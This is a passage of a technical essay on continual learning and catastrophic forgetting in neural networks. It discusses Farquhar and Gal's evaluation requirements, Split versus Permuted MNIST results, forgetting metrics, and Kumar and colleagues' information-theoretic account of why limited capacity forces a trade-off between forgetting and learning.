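# Should a continual learner be allowed to forget? Limited resources, catastrophic forgetting and what to ask of lifelong learning agents

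## What is continual learning, and what counts as forgetting?

Continual learning is a branch of machine learning in which one model trains on a sequence of changing data, without free access to everything it saw earlier. In most other machine learning, an engineer collects a dataset, shuffles it, and trains a model on it until the errors stop falling. Researchers usually divide a continual learner's data stream into tasks, each a stretch of data from one fixed distribution. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, describe the challenge as learning a single model that predicts well on data from any of the tasks, although it trains on them one after another and never deliberately returns to earlier ones.

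The obvious way to avoid forgetting is to keep all the data and retrain on it. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that practitioners tend to retrain the entire network from scratch periodically, even though this takes a lot of computation. But the old data may be unavailable, or there may be too little time to retrain on it. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a diagnostic system that one hospital develops and another refines, when the first hospital's patient records may not leave the building. An advertising system takes in more data than anyone could feasibly keep. A Mars rover may cross into new terrain faster than it could retrain on everything, and it would have to drive back to the old terrain to collect fresh examples of it.

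So the model trains only on the new data, and neural networks trained this way lose their old skills. (A neural network is a function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.) Researchers expected some loss from the start. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

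In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by trial 15. A second experiment was modeled on a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", say) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, but the network forgot it almost at once. Catastrophic forgetting is named for this abruptness and means a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones.

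### Why new training overwrites old skills

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the model's error on the current data (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The loss doesn't include old data, so nothing in the procedure resists a change that ruins an old skill. Two toy models, small enough to work through by hand, show the consequences.

Take a model with one weight, whose prediction is w times the input x. Task A asks it to turn the input 1 into 1, which needs w = 1. Task B asks it to turn 2 into −2, which needs w = −1. Training on A takes the weight to 1; training on B then drags it down to −1, and the prediction for A's input goes from 1 to −1. No cleverer training would have helped. Setting w = 0 gives the answer 0 to both inputs, which is wrong twice. This is forced forgetting: the model cannot hold both the old and the new knowledge, whatever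 the training method. A bigger model could. With a constant b added to the prediction, w = −3 and b = 4 fit both tasks exactly. (Size does not help against a flat contradiction, where the same input should give 1 under A and −1 under B and nothing in the input tells the two apart.)

For example, a model with two weights and two inputs predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A maps the input (1, 0) to 1, and task B maps (1, 1) to 0.

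1. Training starts from the weights (0, 0). Only w₁ affects the prediction for A's input, so gradient descent moves only w₁ and ends at (1, 0). Task A is solved.
2. For B's input these weights predict 1 + 0 = 1, which is too high by 1. Both weights share the blame equally, so gradient descent lowers both at the same rate until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). Task B is solved.
3. The prediction for A's input is now 0.5 instead of 1.

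Yet the weights (1, −1) would have fit both tasks perfectly. Forgetting is avoidable in this sense when some setting of the same model fits both the old and new tasks, but training ends at a different one. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies models of this kind, which have more weights than they need and at least one setting that fits every task. If gradient descent runs until the new task is solved, it ends at the solution nearest the old weights. Starting from (1, 0), training therefore stops at (0.5, −0.5), which is about 0.71 away, rather than at (1, −1), which is 1 away.

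Their analysis also shows that, after one pass through two tasks, the model is safe from forgetting whatever the labels only if the tasks' input directions either coincide or are at right angles. When a single angle separates the tasks, the worst case is 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at the features inside a network. Tasks that share features but use them in misaligned ways interfere more than tasks that are very alike or have nothing in common.

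Repeating tasks reduces forgetting a good deal. If the two-weight model trains on A and B in turn, its prediction for A's input after each round of B goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1, even though the model stores no old data. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting fades in this way whenever a fixed set of tasks repeats, in a cycle or at random. They also construct long sequences of tasks, each appearing only once, that make the model forget almost everything.

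To test whether limited capacity forces a network to forget, one can train the same network on old and new data mixed together. If it learns both, its size was not the obstacle. McCloskey and Cohen's network passed this check on the word lists, and van de Ven and colleagues treat the outcome as typical, concluding that limited capacity is not what causes catastrophic forgetting. That seems right for the classic demonstrations, which used little data relative to the size of the network, but it does not hold everywhere. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with 6 million weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, that could not reach a low loss on its old text and on new data at the same time. Even so, in the same experiments, mixing old examples back into training affected forgetting more than the size of the model did.

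Forgetting can be hard to avoid even when it is avoidable. The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, but a learner that sees only B's data can't distinguish them from (0.5, −0.5) or (7, −7). It needs some information about task A. Knoblauch and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. They show that a learner needs perfect memory of the past if it is always to find a solution that works for every task so far, whenever one exists. The learner's problem is also NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases and most computer scientists believe there is none.

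### How researchers score forgetting

A learner needs stability, the ability to keep useful old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in useful new knowledge. These two needs conflict. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning, while letting them change freely leads to the forgetting seen in the addition experiment. The usual scores are meant to measure both stability and plasticity, but what they measure depends first on a choice about the model's output.

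The standard test bed is Split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits divided into five tasks: telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. A multi-headed model has a separate output layer for each task and is given the task label, so when shown an 8 it only has to choose between 8 and 9. A single-headed model has one output layer for all tasks and must choose among all ten digits. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) regard the single-headed version as much harder and more practical, since task labels aren't supplied outside the laboratory. With labels, the toy model with a single weight could keep one weight for A and another for B, and would no longer be forced to forget. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point about whole networks. If the labels are known, training a separate network for each task prevents forgetting,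 so the only interesting question is whether another method can offer a better combination of resource use and performance.

Chaudhry and colleagues also set out three scores that are now common. Here, a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to k, measured on held-out test data as a fraction between 0 and 1.

- **Average accuracy** is the mean over all tasks seen so far: A(k) = [a(k, 1) + a(k, 2) + … + a(k, k)] / k.
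- **The forgetting measure** compares the best past accuracy on an old task with the present one: f(k, j) = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), where the maximum runs over all earlier stages l < k. The overall score F(k) is the mean of f(k, j) over the k − 1 old tasks.
- **Intransigence** is the shortfall on the newest task: I(k) = r(k) − a(k, k), where r(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on the data of all k tasks together.

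Suppose a learner trains on four tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on the first task after each one is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The forgetting measure is the highest earlier accuracy minus the final accuracy, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Backward transfer, an older score from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after training on the first task, which gives a loss of 0.2. This score doesn't include the temporary improvement from training on the second task.

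Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model forgot an old task or failed to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues imagine one model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and another that does the reverse. Both average 50%. If the first model once scored 100% on the first task, its forgetting is 1 and its intransigence is 0, while the second model's forgetting is 0 and its intransigence is 1, assuming a perfect reference model. None of these scores can separate forced from avoidable forgetting, because when methods that forget less also learn less, as Chaudhry and colleagues observe, either the model has run out of capacity or the method uses its capacity poorly.

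Researchers also disagree about what counts as forgetting. The usual criterion is a drop in test accuracy, but French describes networks that failed every old question and then relearned the old material very quickly, so part of it must have survived in the weights. Later work found that this rapid relearning does not always happen. Other researchers have equated forgetting with change in the weights themselves. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) rejects both criteria and proposes a test in which a learner trains on data generated from its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average, and any drift counts as forgetting. A learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule passes this test, even though its beliefs change with every real observation. Learners trained by gradient descent fail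 it, even on data whose distribution never changes.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) narrows the term in another direction. It defines catastrophic forgetting as "ejecting useful information from memory", so losing information that will never matter again doesn't count. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the broad word and divides forgetting into harmful and beneficial kinds. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what has to be shown. Catastrophic forgetting is bad by definition in the narrow sense, but if it just means a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks, as it usually does, somebody still has to show that the lost skill was worth keeping. The forgetting measure gives every old task equal weight,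 whether or not the task will return.

### The limits a learner can face

The phrase "limited resources" covers at least four different limits that call for different remedies, though continual learning papers often treat them as one.

The number of parameters (the weights and any other adjustable numbers) limits what the model itself can hold. This is the limit that matters in the one-weight example, where no amount of stored data or computing time would help. Storage limits how many old examples the learner can keep beside the model. In the two-weight example, room for one old example is enough. If the learner keeps A's one data point and trains on it together with B's, gradient descent arrives at (1, −1). Computation per step limits how much work the learner can do before the next data arrive, so a learner with every past example on disk may still have time to revisit only a few of them.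 Access to old data is a separate limit. The hospital in Farquhar and Gal's example may have spare storage and computing power, but the law still forbids it to use the first hospital's records.

A method can look excellent by relaxing whichever limit its test leaves free. The three main families of methods each spend a different resource:

- Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to old tasks; in the two-weight example, a penalty on moving w₁ alone would steer training on B to (1, −1), and the best-known versions derive such penalties from Bayesian reasoning.
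- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into training on new ones, and pays for it in storage and computation.
- Growing architectures add new parts to the network for each new task and leave the old parts alone, which protects old skills completely in designs such as progressive networks but, as Chen and Liu (2018), in the textbook chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out, can make the number of parameters explode as tasks accumulate.

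## What did Farquhar and Gal ask of a continual learner?

By 2018 several new methods were scoring well on the standard continual learning tests. Farquhar and Gal argued that the tests were too easy, in a way that favoured one family of methods. They listed desiderata, or requirements for a fair experiment, and showed that leading methods fail on a very simple experiment that meets all of them. They didn't insist that every study meet every requirement, but they asked researchers to state which ones a study leaves out.

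The favoured methods are what they call prior-focused. These summarise the old tasks as a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that reflects which values are plausible given the old data, and then penalise the model for departing from it. The two relevant here are elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and variational continual learning (VCL). Likelihood-focused methods instead estimate how well the current model fits the old data, usually by replay. Both terms come from a companion paper, Farquhar and Gal's *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (2019), and are still used in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of the field. In theory, a perfect prior would contain all the relevant information in the old data, so the data would never be needed again. Real methods only approximate this prior, and the dispute is over whether the approximation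 is good enough.

### Five requirements for a fair test

Besides the hospital, the advertising system and the Mars rover, Farquhar and Gal describe a safety system for wind turbines. It predicts the wind speed an hour ahead so the turbines can shut down before a storm, but wind patterns change with the seasons. They think all four cases share the same basic needs, which they illustrate with the rover.

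1. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones, closely enough that the model sometimes makes confident predictions of old classes when it first meets the new data. New situations usually look confusingly like old ones. A popular test called Permuted MNIST, which scrambles the pixels of every image, would correspond to randomly rewiring all the rover's sensors whenever the terrain changed.
2. All tasks should share one output layer. The rover drives the same motors on every terrain.
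3. The model should not receive task labels at test time. A rover that could reliably tell rock from dust could use a separate model for each, and might not need continual learning at all.
4. The learner should not have unconstrained retraining on old tasks. The rover has left its old terrain behind, and in other applications privacy law may forbid keeping even a few old records.
5. There should be more than two tasks. The rover may face an open-ended number, and a method can cope with one earlier task and still fail with several. EWC, for instance, judges how much each weight mattered from an approximation that is accurate only near the weights the model had at the time. After many tasks the weights may be far from there.

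The argument about task labels is less convincing when memory is limited, since separate models take up space. Farquhar and Gal themselves set aside growing architectures largely because of the memory they need.

Farquhar and Gal also allow exceptions. VCL's inventors wanted fast adaptation to tasks with known labels, so they could reasonably use those labels. A robot that learns in a simulator can revisit old tasks whenever its engineers like. An earlier version of Farquhar and Gal's paper ruled out all retraining, even on small amounts of stored data, but the final version rules out only "unconstrained" retraining. This matters for reading their results, because the methods that do well all carry either stored images or a generator of imitations from task to task, along with the main model. A hospital that may not keep any old records could not use the methods that store images.

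A further list sets out harder challenges for later work:

- task boundaries that nobody announces to the learner
- tasks that change gradually
- tasks that overlap, for example by sharing some classes
- very long sequences of tasks
- limits on time, computation and memory
- strict privacy guarantees

Farquhar and Gal suggest ways to build most of these from the same handwritten digits. An experimenter could withhold the signal that a new dataset has arrived, change the mix of digits gradually, put the same digit in several tasks at different frequencies, or add characters from another source to make a longer sequence. The experimenter could also record the training time and memory that each new task takes. Farquhar and Gal deliberately avoid requiring harder images because they worry that researchers will move on to more complex datasets, keep the same flawed experimental designs, and mistake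 the result for progress.

### What happens without task labels

The simplest experiment that meets all five requirements is single-headed Split MNIST. Farquhar and Gal ran five methods on it:

- VCL alone, which relies entirely on the prior.
- EWC, as a check that any failure is not peculiar to VCL.
- VCL with a coreset, a small store of 40 images from each task, on which the model trains again just before testing.
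- The coreset alone, with the same training but with the prior reset to its original form for every task.
- Variational generative replay (VGR), which trains a generator to imitate each digit and mixes the imitations into later training, at 6,000 images per digit.

The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. VCL alone and EWC forgot the old tasks completely, and all their accuracy came from the latest pair of digits. VGR averaged 96% accuracy at the end of the sequence. VCL with a coreset did much better than VCL alone, but using the coreset without the updated prior worked exactly as well. The updated prior, which is the part of the method with the Bayesian justification, therefore added nothing here.

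Farquhar and Gal then violated the requirements one at a time. In the multi-headed version, every method looked good. Every method also succeeded when training stayed single-headed but they blanked out all the outputs at test time except the two belonging to the right task. This second result is evidence against describing the single-headed failure as a total loss of old knowledge. A network trained with VCL can still tell a 0 from a 1 if the other eight digits are ruled out. Otherwise, it labels both as one of the digits it saw most recently. It has lost the ability to compare old classes with new ones, which is a real failure in a rover or a hospital, but much of what it learned about the old digits is still in the weights.

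Breaking the other requirements had mixed effects. The prior-focused methods still did poorly after looping through the tasks several times, so an experiment that allows retraining may not be biased in their favour, although it is still unrealistic. Stopping after two tasks would have hidden the gap between VGR and VCL with a coreset. Some scores were lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but the methods ranked the same in the single-headed test, and the multi-headed test still did not separate them clearly. This supports the claim that experimental design matters more than the difficulty of the images, at least for these two datasets.

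The findings have held up well. De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, ran Split MNIST with and without task labels:

| Method | Accuracy with task labels | Accuracy without task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all tasks together | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Plain sequential training, no protection | 98.1% | 19.3% |
| EWC | 97.2% | 19.8% |
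| Synaptic intelligence, a similar penalty method | 97.5% | 19.7% |
| Replay with 200 stored examples | 98.6% | 71.1% |
| Equilibrium Fisher Control, their own method | 98.3% | 51.4% |

The row for plain sequential training is the strongest evidence against the older tests. A network with no protection against forgetting scores 98.1% when it gets task labels, slightly above EWC, so a high score on the labelled version doesn't show that a method prevents forgetting. Without labels, the penalty methods stay close to 20%, the score for knowing one task out of five. Some researchers have adjusted their tests accordingly. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) attributes the 97% to 98% scores of variational methods on multi-headed Split MNIST to the separate heads, and adds a harder version of the test.

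Zhuo, Hao and Kuruoğlu (2025), in *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation*, explicitly adopt Farquhar and Gal's requirements. Their fully connected network reached 21.6% accuracy with EWC and 10.2% with prior-focused VCL, compared with 90.5% when it replayed 256 stored images per task. EWC rose to 73.4% when they pretrained a network on handwritten letters and froze every layer except the last, which left EWC much less to protect. Unprotected training stayed at 19.8% in the same setup. Pretraining and freezing helped EWC far less on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where EWC reached 31.9% and replay 62.6%.

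Researchers agree less about why the penalties fail. Farquhar and Gal blame the approximation, since a simple distribution over the weights can't capture everything the old data implied. De Haan and colleagues think the problem is that a penalty depends only on the weights. When the model trains on a new digit, part of the gradient teaches the new class and part pushes down the outputs for old classes. This harmful part differs from image to image, but the penalty pushes the same way whatever the image, so it can offset the harm only on average. They tested this on a network small enough that they could compute the full Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive the old task's loss is to joint changes in the weights. EWC keeps only the matrix's diagonal, which treats each weight separately. Even with the full matrix, the penalty did not make training converge on a solution for old and new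 classes together.

The experiment is good evidence that better versions of the usual penalty won't be enough, but the general argument seems too broad, because it would also rule out a penalty that works very well. The exact loss on the old data also depends only on the weights, and adding it to the new loss is the same as training on all the data together. A more likely explanation is that even the full matrix describes the old loss accurately only near the old weights. The problem would then be a poor approximation, much as Farquhar and Gal suspected.

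De Haan and colleagues' own method turns the penalty into a signal that acts on the network's activity for each image before the weights change, instead of adding the penalty after the gradient. It reaches 51.4% without storing old images, a large improvement on EWC. But every learning step has to run the network until its activity settles, which they acknowledge does not scale well to larger networks.

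### Why Permuted MNIST flatters prior-focused methods

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced Permuted MNIST in 2013 to test whether networks form high-level concepts that they can reuse when the pixels are rearranged. It later became a standard test of forgetting. The first task uses ordinary digits, and each later task rearranges the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. All tasks share the labels 0 to 9 and the same output layer. Almost every continual learning method does well on it, including the ones that fail badly on single-headed Split MNIST.

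Farquhar and Gal suspected that the scrambling makes the model's predictions uncertain, and that this protects its old knowledge. To test this, they trained a VCL model on a task A and then watched its first few updates on a task B. In the Split version, A was the digits 0 to 4 and B the digits 5 to 9. In the Permuted version, A was ordinary MNIST and B a scrambled copy. They measured 15 batches of 16 images and averaged over 100 runs.

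1. In the Split version the new digits look like old ones, so the model makes confident mistakes. Farquhar and Gal measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and grows as the probability spreads out. Early in task B the average entropy was 0.003 in the Split version and 0.453 in the Permuted version.
2. Confident mistakes produce large gradients at the outputs for old classes. For class k the gradient at the output is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Suppose the model sees a 7 and predicts a 1 with probability 0.99. The gradient at the output for 1 is 0.99, a strong push against an old class that ought to be left alone. If the model had spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, that gradient would have been only 0.1.
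3. These gradients compete with the prior. A prior-focused method trains on the sum of two terms, one for the fit to new data and one for the distance from the old model. The distance term doesn't depend on the new data. It also exerts no pull at the very start of task B, when the weights have not yet moved. Large gradients from the new data can therefore carry the weights a long way before the prior has much influence.

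The measurements fit this account. In the early batches, the final-layer gradients from new data were much larger on Split MNIST than on Permuted MNIST, both in absolute terms and relative to the prior term. A flawed prior can still work on Permuted MNIST because the new data do little to move the weights away from it.

Farquhar and Gal call the mechanism a hypothesis, and there are reasons for caution. If the correct class has predicted probability p, the absolute gradients over all the outputs add up to 2(1 − p), which is nearly 2 for a confident mistake and 1.8 for an even spread over ten classes. So uncertainty mostly spreads the error around and reduces the total only a little. An entropy of 0.453 isn't very uncertain either. With natural logarithms, it is about what a model gets by giving 83% to one class and 17% to another, whereas an even spread over ten classes would give 2.3. Some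 of the gap could also come from a difference between the two versions that is unrelated to confidence. In the Split version, none of the new images belongs to an old class, so every image pushes the old outputs down. In the Permuted version, all ten classes keep appearing, so the pushes partly cancel. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on which explanation is right, since the same methods pass one test and fail the other.

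Giving the prior more weight doesn't seem to fix the problem. Farquhar and Gal report that the strength of EWC's penalty, which sets that weight, made little difference to its performance on single-headed Split MNIST. Zhuo and colleagues got 21.6% after searching over strengths from 1 to 10,000.

### Can the model tell a new task from an old one?

Most methods need a signal for each new task, which is one of the conveniences that Farquhar and Gal's further list would remove. A model could do without this signal if its uncertainty rose noticeably whenever unfamiliar data arrived. VCL and VGR both use Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over possible weights instead of a single setting. This provides a natural measure of uncertainty, because the model is uncertain about an image when different plausible settings of the weights give different predictions for it.

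Farquhar and Gal first checked whether uncertainty separates tasks the model has seen from tasks it hasn't. After each stage of single-headed Split MNIST, they measured the model's uncertainty on the data from all five tasks. They marked a task as unseen if its uncertainty exceeded that of the current task by more than a chosen factor, which they varied between 1 and 10. They scored the results by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. VGR scored 1 and VCL 0.76. The test is small, with only 25 combinations of stage and task, ten of which involve unseen tasks. VCL's low score still matters because the whole method depends on the distribution over weights accurately recording past learning. Farquhar and Gal found that after the first task this distribution no longer distinguished data the model had trained on from data it had not seen.

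Farquhar and Gal separately tested whether a model can detect when the task changes, using only VGR. On Fashion-MNIST, the model's uncertainty jumped at the start of every new task. They propose comparing the uncertainty on incoming data with its running average before each pass through the data. The system treats a large jump as a task boundary and then trains a generator on a saved copy of the previous pass's data. It doesn't need to be told when a new task starts, but it uses some extra memory and computation.

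### Did they think a good learner may forget?

Farquhar and Gal treat forgetting as a failure throughout the paper. They define the challenge as predicting well on data from any of the tasks, and their rover "must remain able to manoeuvre on old terrain". Their scores average accuracy over all the tasks so far, so a lost skill always lowers the learner's score. Privacy law may require a hospital to delete old records, but they want the model to keep what it learned from those records. They take the same view in the earlier version of the paper.

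Farquhar and Gal recognise that resources are limited. They write that methods which update quickly or use a small, fixed memory are widely acknowledged to be more useful than those with large computational overheads. They therefore object to reporting a single accuracy and a single running time. In their Timed Split MNIST experiment, they ran VCL and VGR with many different settings, varying, for example, the length of training and the number of generated images, and plotted accuracy against the time taken. On the single-headed test, no setting made VCL accurate or VGR fast. They conclude that training time and accuracy are design choices that have to be traded off according to the application, and that memory can be treated in the same way.

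This comes close to accepting some forgetting. An engineer who picks a faster setting of VGR accepts lower average accuracy in exchange for speed, and some of the lost accuracy may be on old tasks. But Farquhar and Gal never argue that losing an old skill could itself be the right decision because the memory or computation would be more useful elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues argued this explicitly five years later.

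The five requirements also don't cover whether an old task will return. The wind turbine will face winter conditions again every year, but an advertising system may never again need what it learned about a product that has left the market. Split MNIST does not distinguish between these cases. EWC's score of about 20% is a serious failure if the old digits return, but throughout the experiment the model learned to classify the pair of digits it was currently training on.

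## Why does limited capacity force a choice between remembering and learning?

The case for letting a learner forget starts from the fact that its data stream never ends but its memory is finite. Kumar and colleagues call everything an agent has seen and done by time t its history, H(t), and everything it carries from one moment to the next its agent state, U(t). (An agent is a learner that acts, and making a prediction counts as acting.) The history grows at every step, so an agent that can do only a fixed amount of work per step cannot reread all of it each time and has to act on the agent state instead.

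The agent picks its next action from its state U(t) alone. It then computes U(t+1) from U(t), that action and the next observation, without going back to the history. It therefore cannot recover information lost from the state unless the environment supplies it again. For a network that trains on each example once and then discards it, the state is just the weights and the current input. If the network also stores old examples for replay, the replay buffer is part of the state too.

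Kumar and colleagues measure how much information an agent's state holds by its entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to write the state down using the best possible code. The agent's information capacity is the upper limit on this entropy. Even a simple summary can outgrow a fixed capacity. If an agent watches a coin and stores only the proportion of heads, there are 1,001 possible proportions after 1,000 flips, which take up to 10 bits to tell apart. After a million flips, they take up to 20 bits. An agent with a fixed capacity must eventually round the proportion off.

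### How computation limits memory

Kumar and colleagues think that computation usually runs out before memory does, and that in practical designs it also limits the agent's capacity, so memory can be scarce even though disk space is cheap. They consider three ways to give an agent more memory.

- A single network with N weights, each stored in K bits, can hold at most NK bits. It uses every weight to make a prediction and adjusts every weight to learn, so doubling the memory roughly doubles the work per step.
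- A sparse mixture of experts consists of many separate networks and a gating network that picks one of them for each input. Only the chosen network runs and trains, which makes extra memory cheap. But the gating network has to score every expert, and that work grows with their number.
- An external memory holds old examples outside the network, and the agent looks up similar ones when a new input arrives, as many chatbots do. A larger store takes longer to search.

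The external memory is the weakest of these cases, and Kumar and colleagues concede that computation does not limit capacity in principle. An agent could keep its whole history on disk and read a few random entries at each step. They also argue more generally that a machine performing a fixed number of operations per step can carry out only finitely many functions from inputs to actions, so its effective capacity is finite. That is true, but the limit can be enormous, because a 30-bit address can pick out any one of a billion stored items. An agent that knows where to look can therefore use a very large memory with little computation.

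A network's size is also a poor guide to how much it has learned. Kumar and colleagues expect networks trained by gradient descent to hold far less than NK bits about their data, because much of their size only makes training easier. Distillation, which trains a small network on the outputs of a large one, provides some evidence for this. The small network typically performs much better than it would if trained on the original labels, so it had enough capacity to do better. A network that forgets may therefore still have unused capacity.

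### What a small memory costs

Kumar and colleagues analyze how a limited agent state affects prediction error in supervised learning. At each step the agent sees an input, gives a probability for every possible label, and then sees the correct label, Y(t+1). They compare three predictions: the best one possible given the full history, the best one possible given only the agent state, and the one the agent actually makes. The gap between the first two is the informational error, which comes from information the state lacks. The gap between the last two is the inferential error, which comes from using the state badly. When the gaps are measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the two errors add up exactly, on average, to the total gap between the first and third predictions.

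The argument about capacity concerns only the informational error, which equals

I(Y(t+1); H(t) | U(t)).

Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), is the amount by which learning B would reduce uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. The informational error is therefore how much the full history would reduce uncertainty about the next label for someone who already knows the state.

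An agent that retains nothing from its history starts with some initial error. Kumar and colleagues prove that the state can reduce this error by at most I(Y(t+1); U(t)), the information it holds about the next label, and that

I(Y(t+1); U(t)) ≤ entropy of U(t).

The useful information in an agent's state cannot exceed the total information in it. This limit almost never matters for a single label, because a label with ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits and any real network holds far more. It matters when the agent doesn't know which question will come next. For example, an agent with room for 100 bits might face a question about one of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, picked at random. If it stores 100 facts exactly and guesses the rest, it will be right 55% of the time. A code that keeps an approximate record of all 1,000 can do better, but no code can get above about 68%. When new facts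 arrive, an agent with a full memory must either give up some of what it holds or ignore them.

Kumar and colleagues define both options exactly. The informational error is a sum over lags k = 0, 1, …, t, and each lag contributes two terms:

forgetting at lag k = I(Y(t+1); U(t−k−1) | U(t−k), O(t−k), …, O(t))

implasticity at lag k = I(Y(t+1); O(t−k) | U(t−k), O(t−k+1), …, O(t))

Here k counts steps back from the present, and O(t−k) is the observation at that step. The agent moved from the old state U(t−k−1) to the new state U(t−k) when it saw this observation. The forgetting term is information about the next label that was in the old state but is not in the new state or in any observation from that step onwards. The implasticity term is information about the next label that was in O(t−k) but that the agent failed to take in and no later observation has supplied.

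For example, suppose an agent with one bit of memory sees a fair coin flip, stores it, and then sees a second flip. The next label will be a copy of one of the two flips. If the agent overwrites the first flip with the second and the label is a copy of the first, its forgetting is 1 bit and its implasticity is 0. If the label is a copy of the second instead, both are 0, even though the agent has lost the first flip. If the agent keeps the first flip and the label is a copy of the second, its forgetting is 0 and its implasticity is 1 bit.

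The last case shows how much this definition differs from the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues. Under this definition, losing information matters only if the information would have improved a later prediction.

The definition is also narrower than the everyday sense of forgetting, because it assumes an agent that makes perfect use of the information in its state. Farquhar and Gal's VCL network, for example, could still tell a 0 from a 1 when they blanked out the other outputs. Part of its failure on the full test was therefore inferential error, which capacity limits cannot explain.

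### A one-bit learner in a world that never changes

Limited memory can make an agent forget and relearn endlessly, even in a world that doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues show this with a small example. The environment produces a sequence of bits. The first is a fair coin flip, and each later bit differs from the one before with a fixed probability p. The agent has to predict the next bit, but doesn't know p at the start.

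Suppose p is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. An agent with unlimited memory eventually learns which it is. If p is 0.9, the agent always predicts a flip and is right 90% of the time. If p is 0.3, it always predicts no flip and is right 70% of the time. Its long-run accuracy, averaged over the two cases, is 80%.

If the agent has only one bit of memory, it must store the latest bit to make a sensible prediction, which leaves no room for evidence about p. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of a flip is 0.6, so the agent always predicts a flip. It is right 90% of the time in one case and 30% in the other, or 60% on average, and it never improves.

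Kumar and colleagues describe storing the latest bit as the optimal solution, which is not quite right for these numbers. Another one-bit rule does slightly better. The agent stores 0 if its stored bit and the new bit are both 1, stores 1 otherwise, and predicts that the next bit will equal the stored one. The correction is small, and the general point survives it, but more memory closes the gap quickly:

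| Memory | Accuracy if p = 0.9 | Accuracy if p = 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| One bit: the latest bit | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One bit: the alternative rule | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Two bits: the latest bit, and whether it was a flip | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Four bits: the latest bit, and a counter from 0 to 7 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The two-bit agent predicts that whatever happened last will happen again, so it changes its prediction after every error, although the world stays the same. The four-bit agent moves its counter up after each flip and down otherwise, and predicts a flip when the counter is at 4 or more. It would gain almost nothing from a bigger memory.

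The example proves that a shortage of memory can cause a permanent loss, but the loss is large only when the memory is small compared with what there is to know. Kumar and colleagues think that agents in complex environments are usually in this situation. They imagine a network that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large network learns both patterns and then stops learning. A network with room for only one pattern does best to relearn each one when its season arrives, much as people relearn how to fill in tax forms every year.

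### Why a smaller memory need not forget faster

It is tempting to conclude that the less memory a learner has, the faster it should forget. Another of Kumar and colleagues' examples shows that this does not follow. An agent tracks a hidden quantity θ that drifts over time. At each step θ keeps a fraction η of its value and receives a random push, which they scale so that θ always has variance 1. The agent never sees θ itself, only noisy readings of it, Y. It keeps a single number U as its state and updates it by

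U(t+1) = U(t) + α(Y(t+1) − U(t)) + Q(t+1).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α gives the latest reading more weight relative to the past. Q is a rounding error that arises because the agent cannot store U with infinite precision. Kumar and colleagues treat Q as random noise and make it just large enough that the state holds a fixed amount of information about the history.

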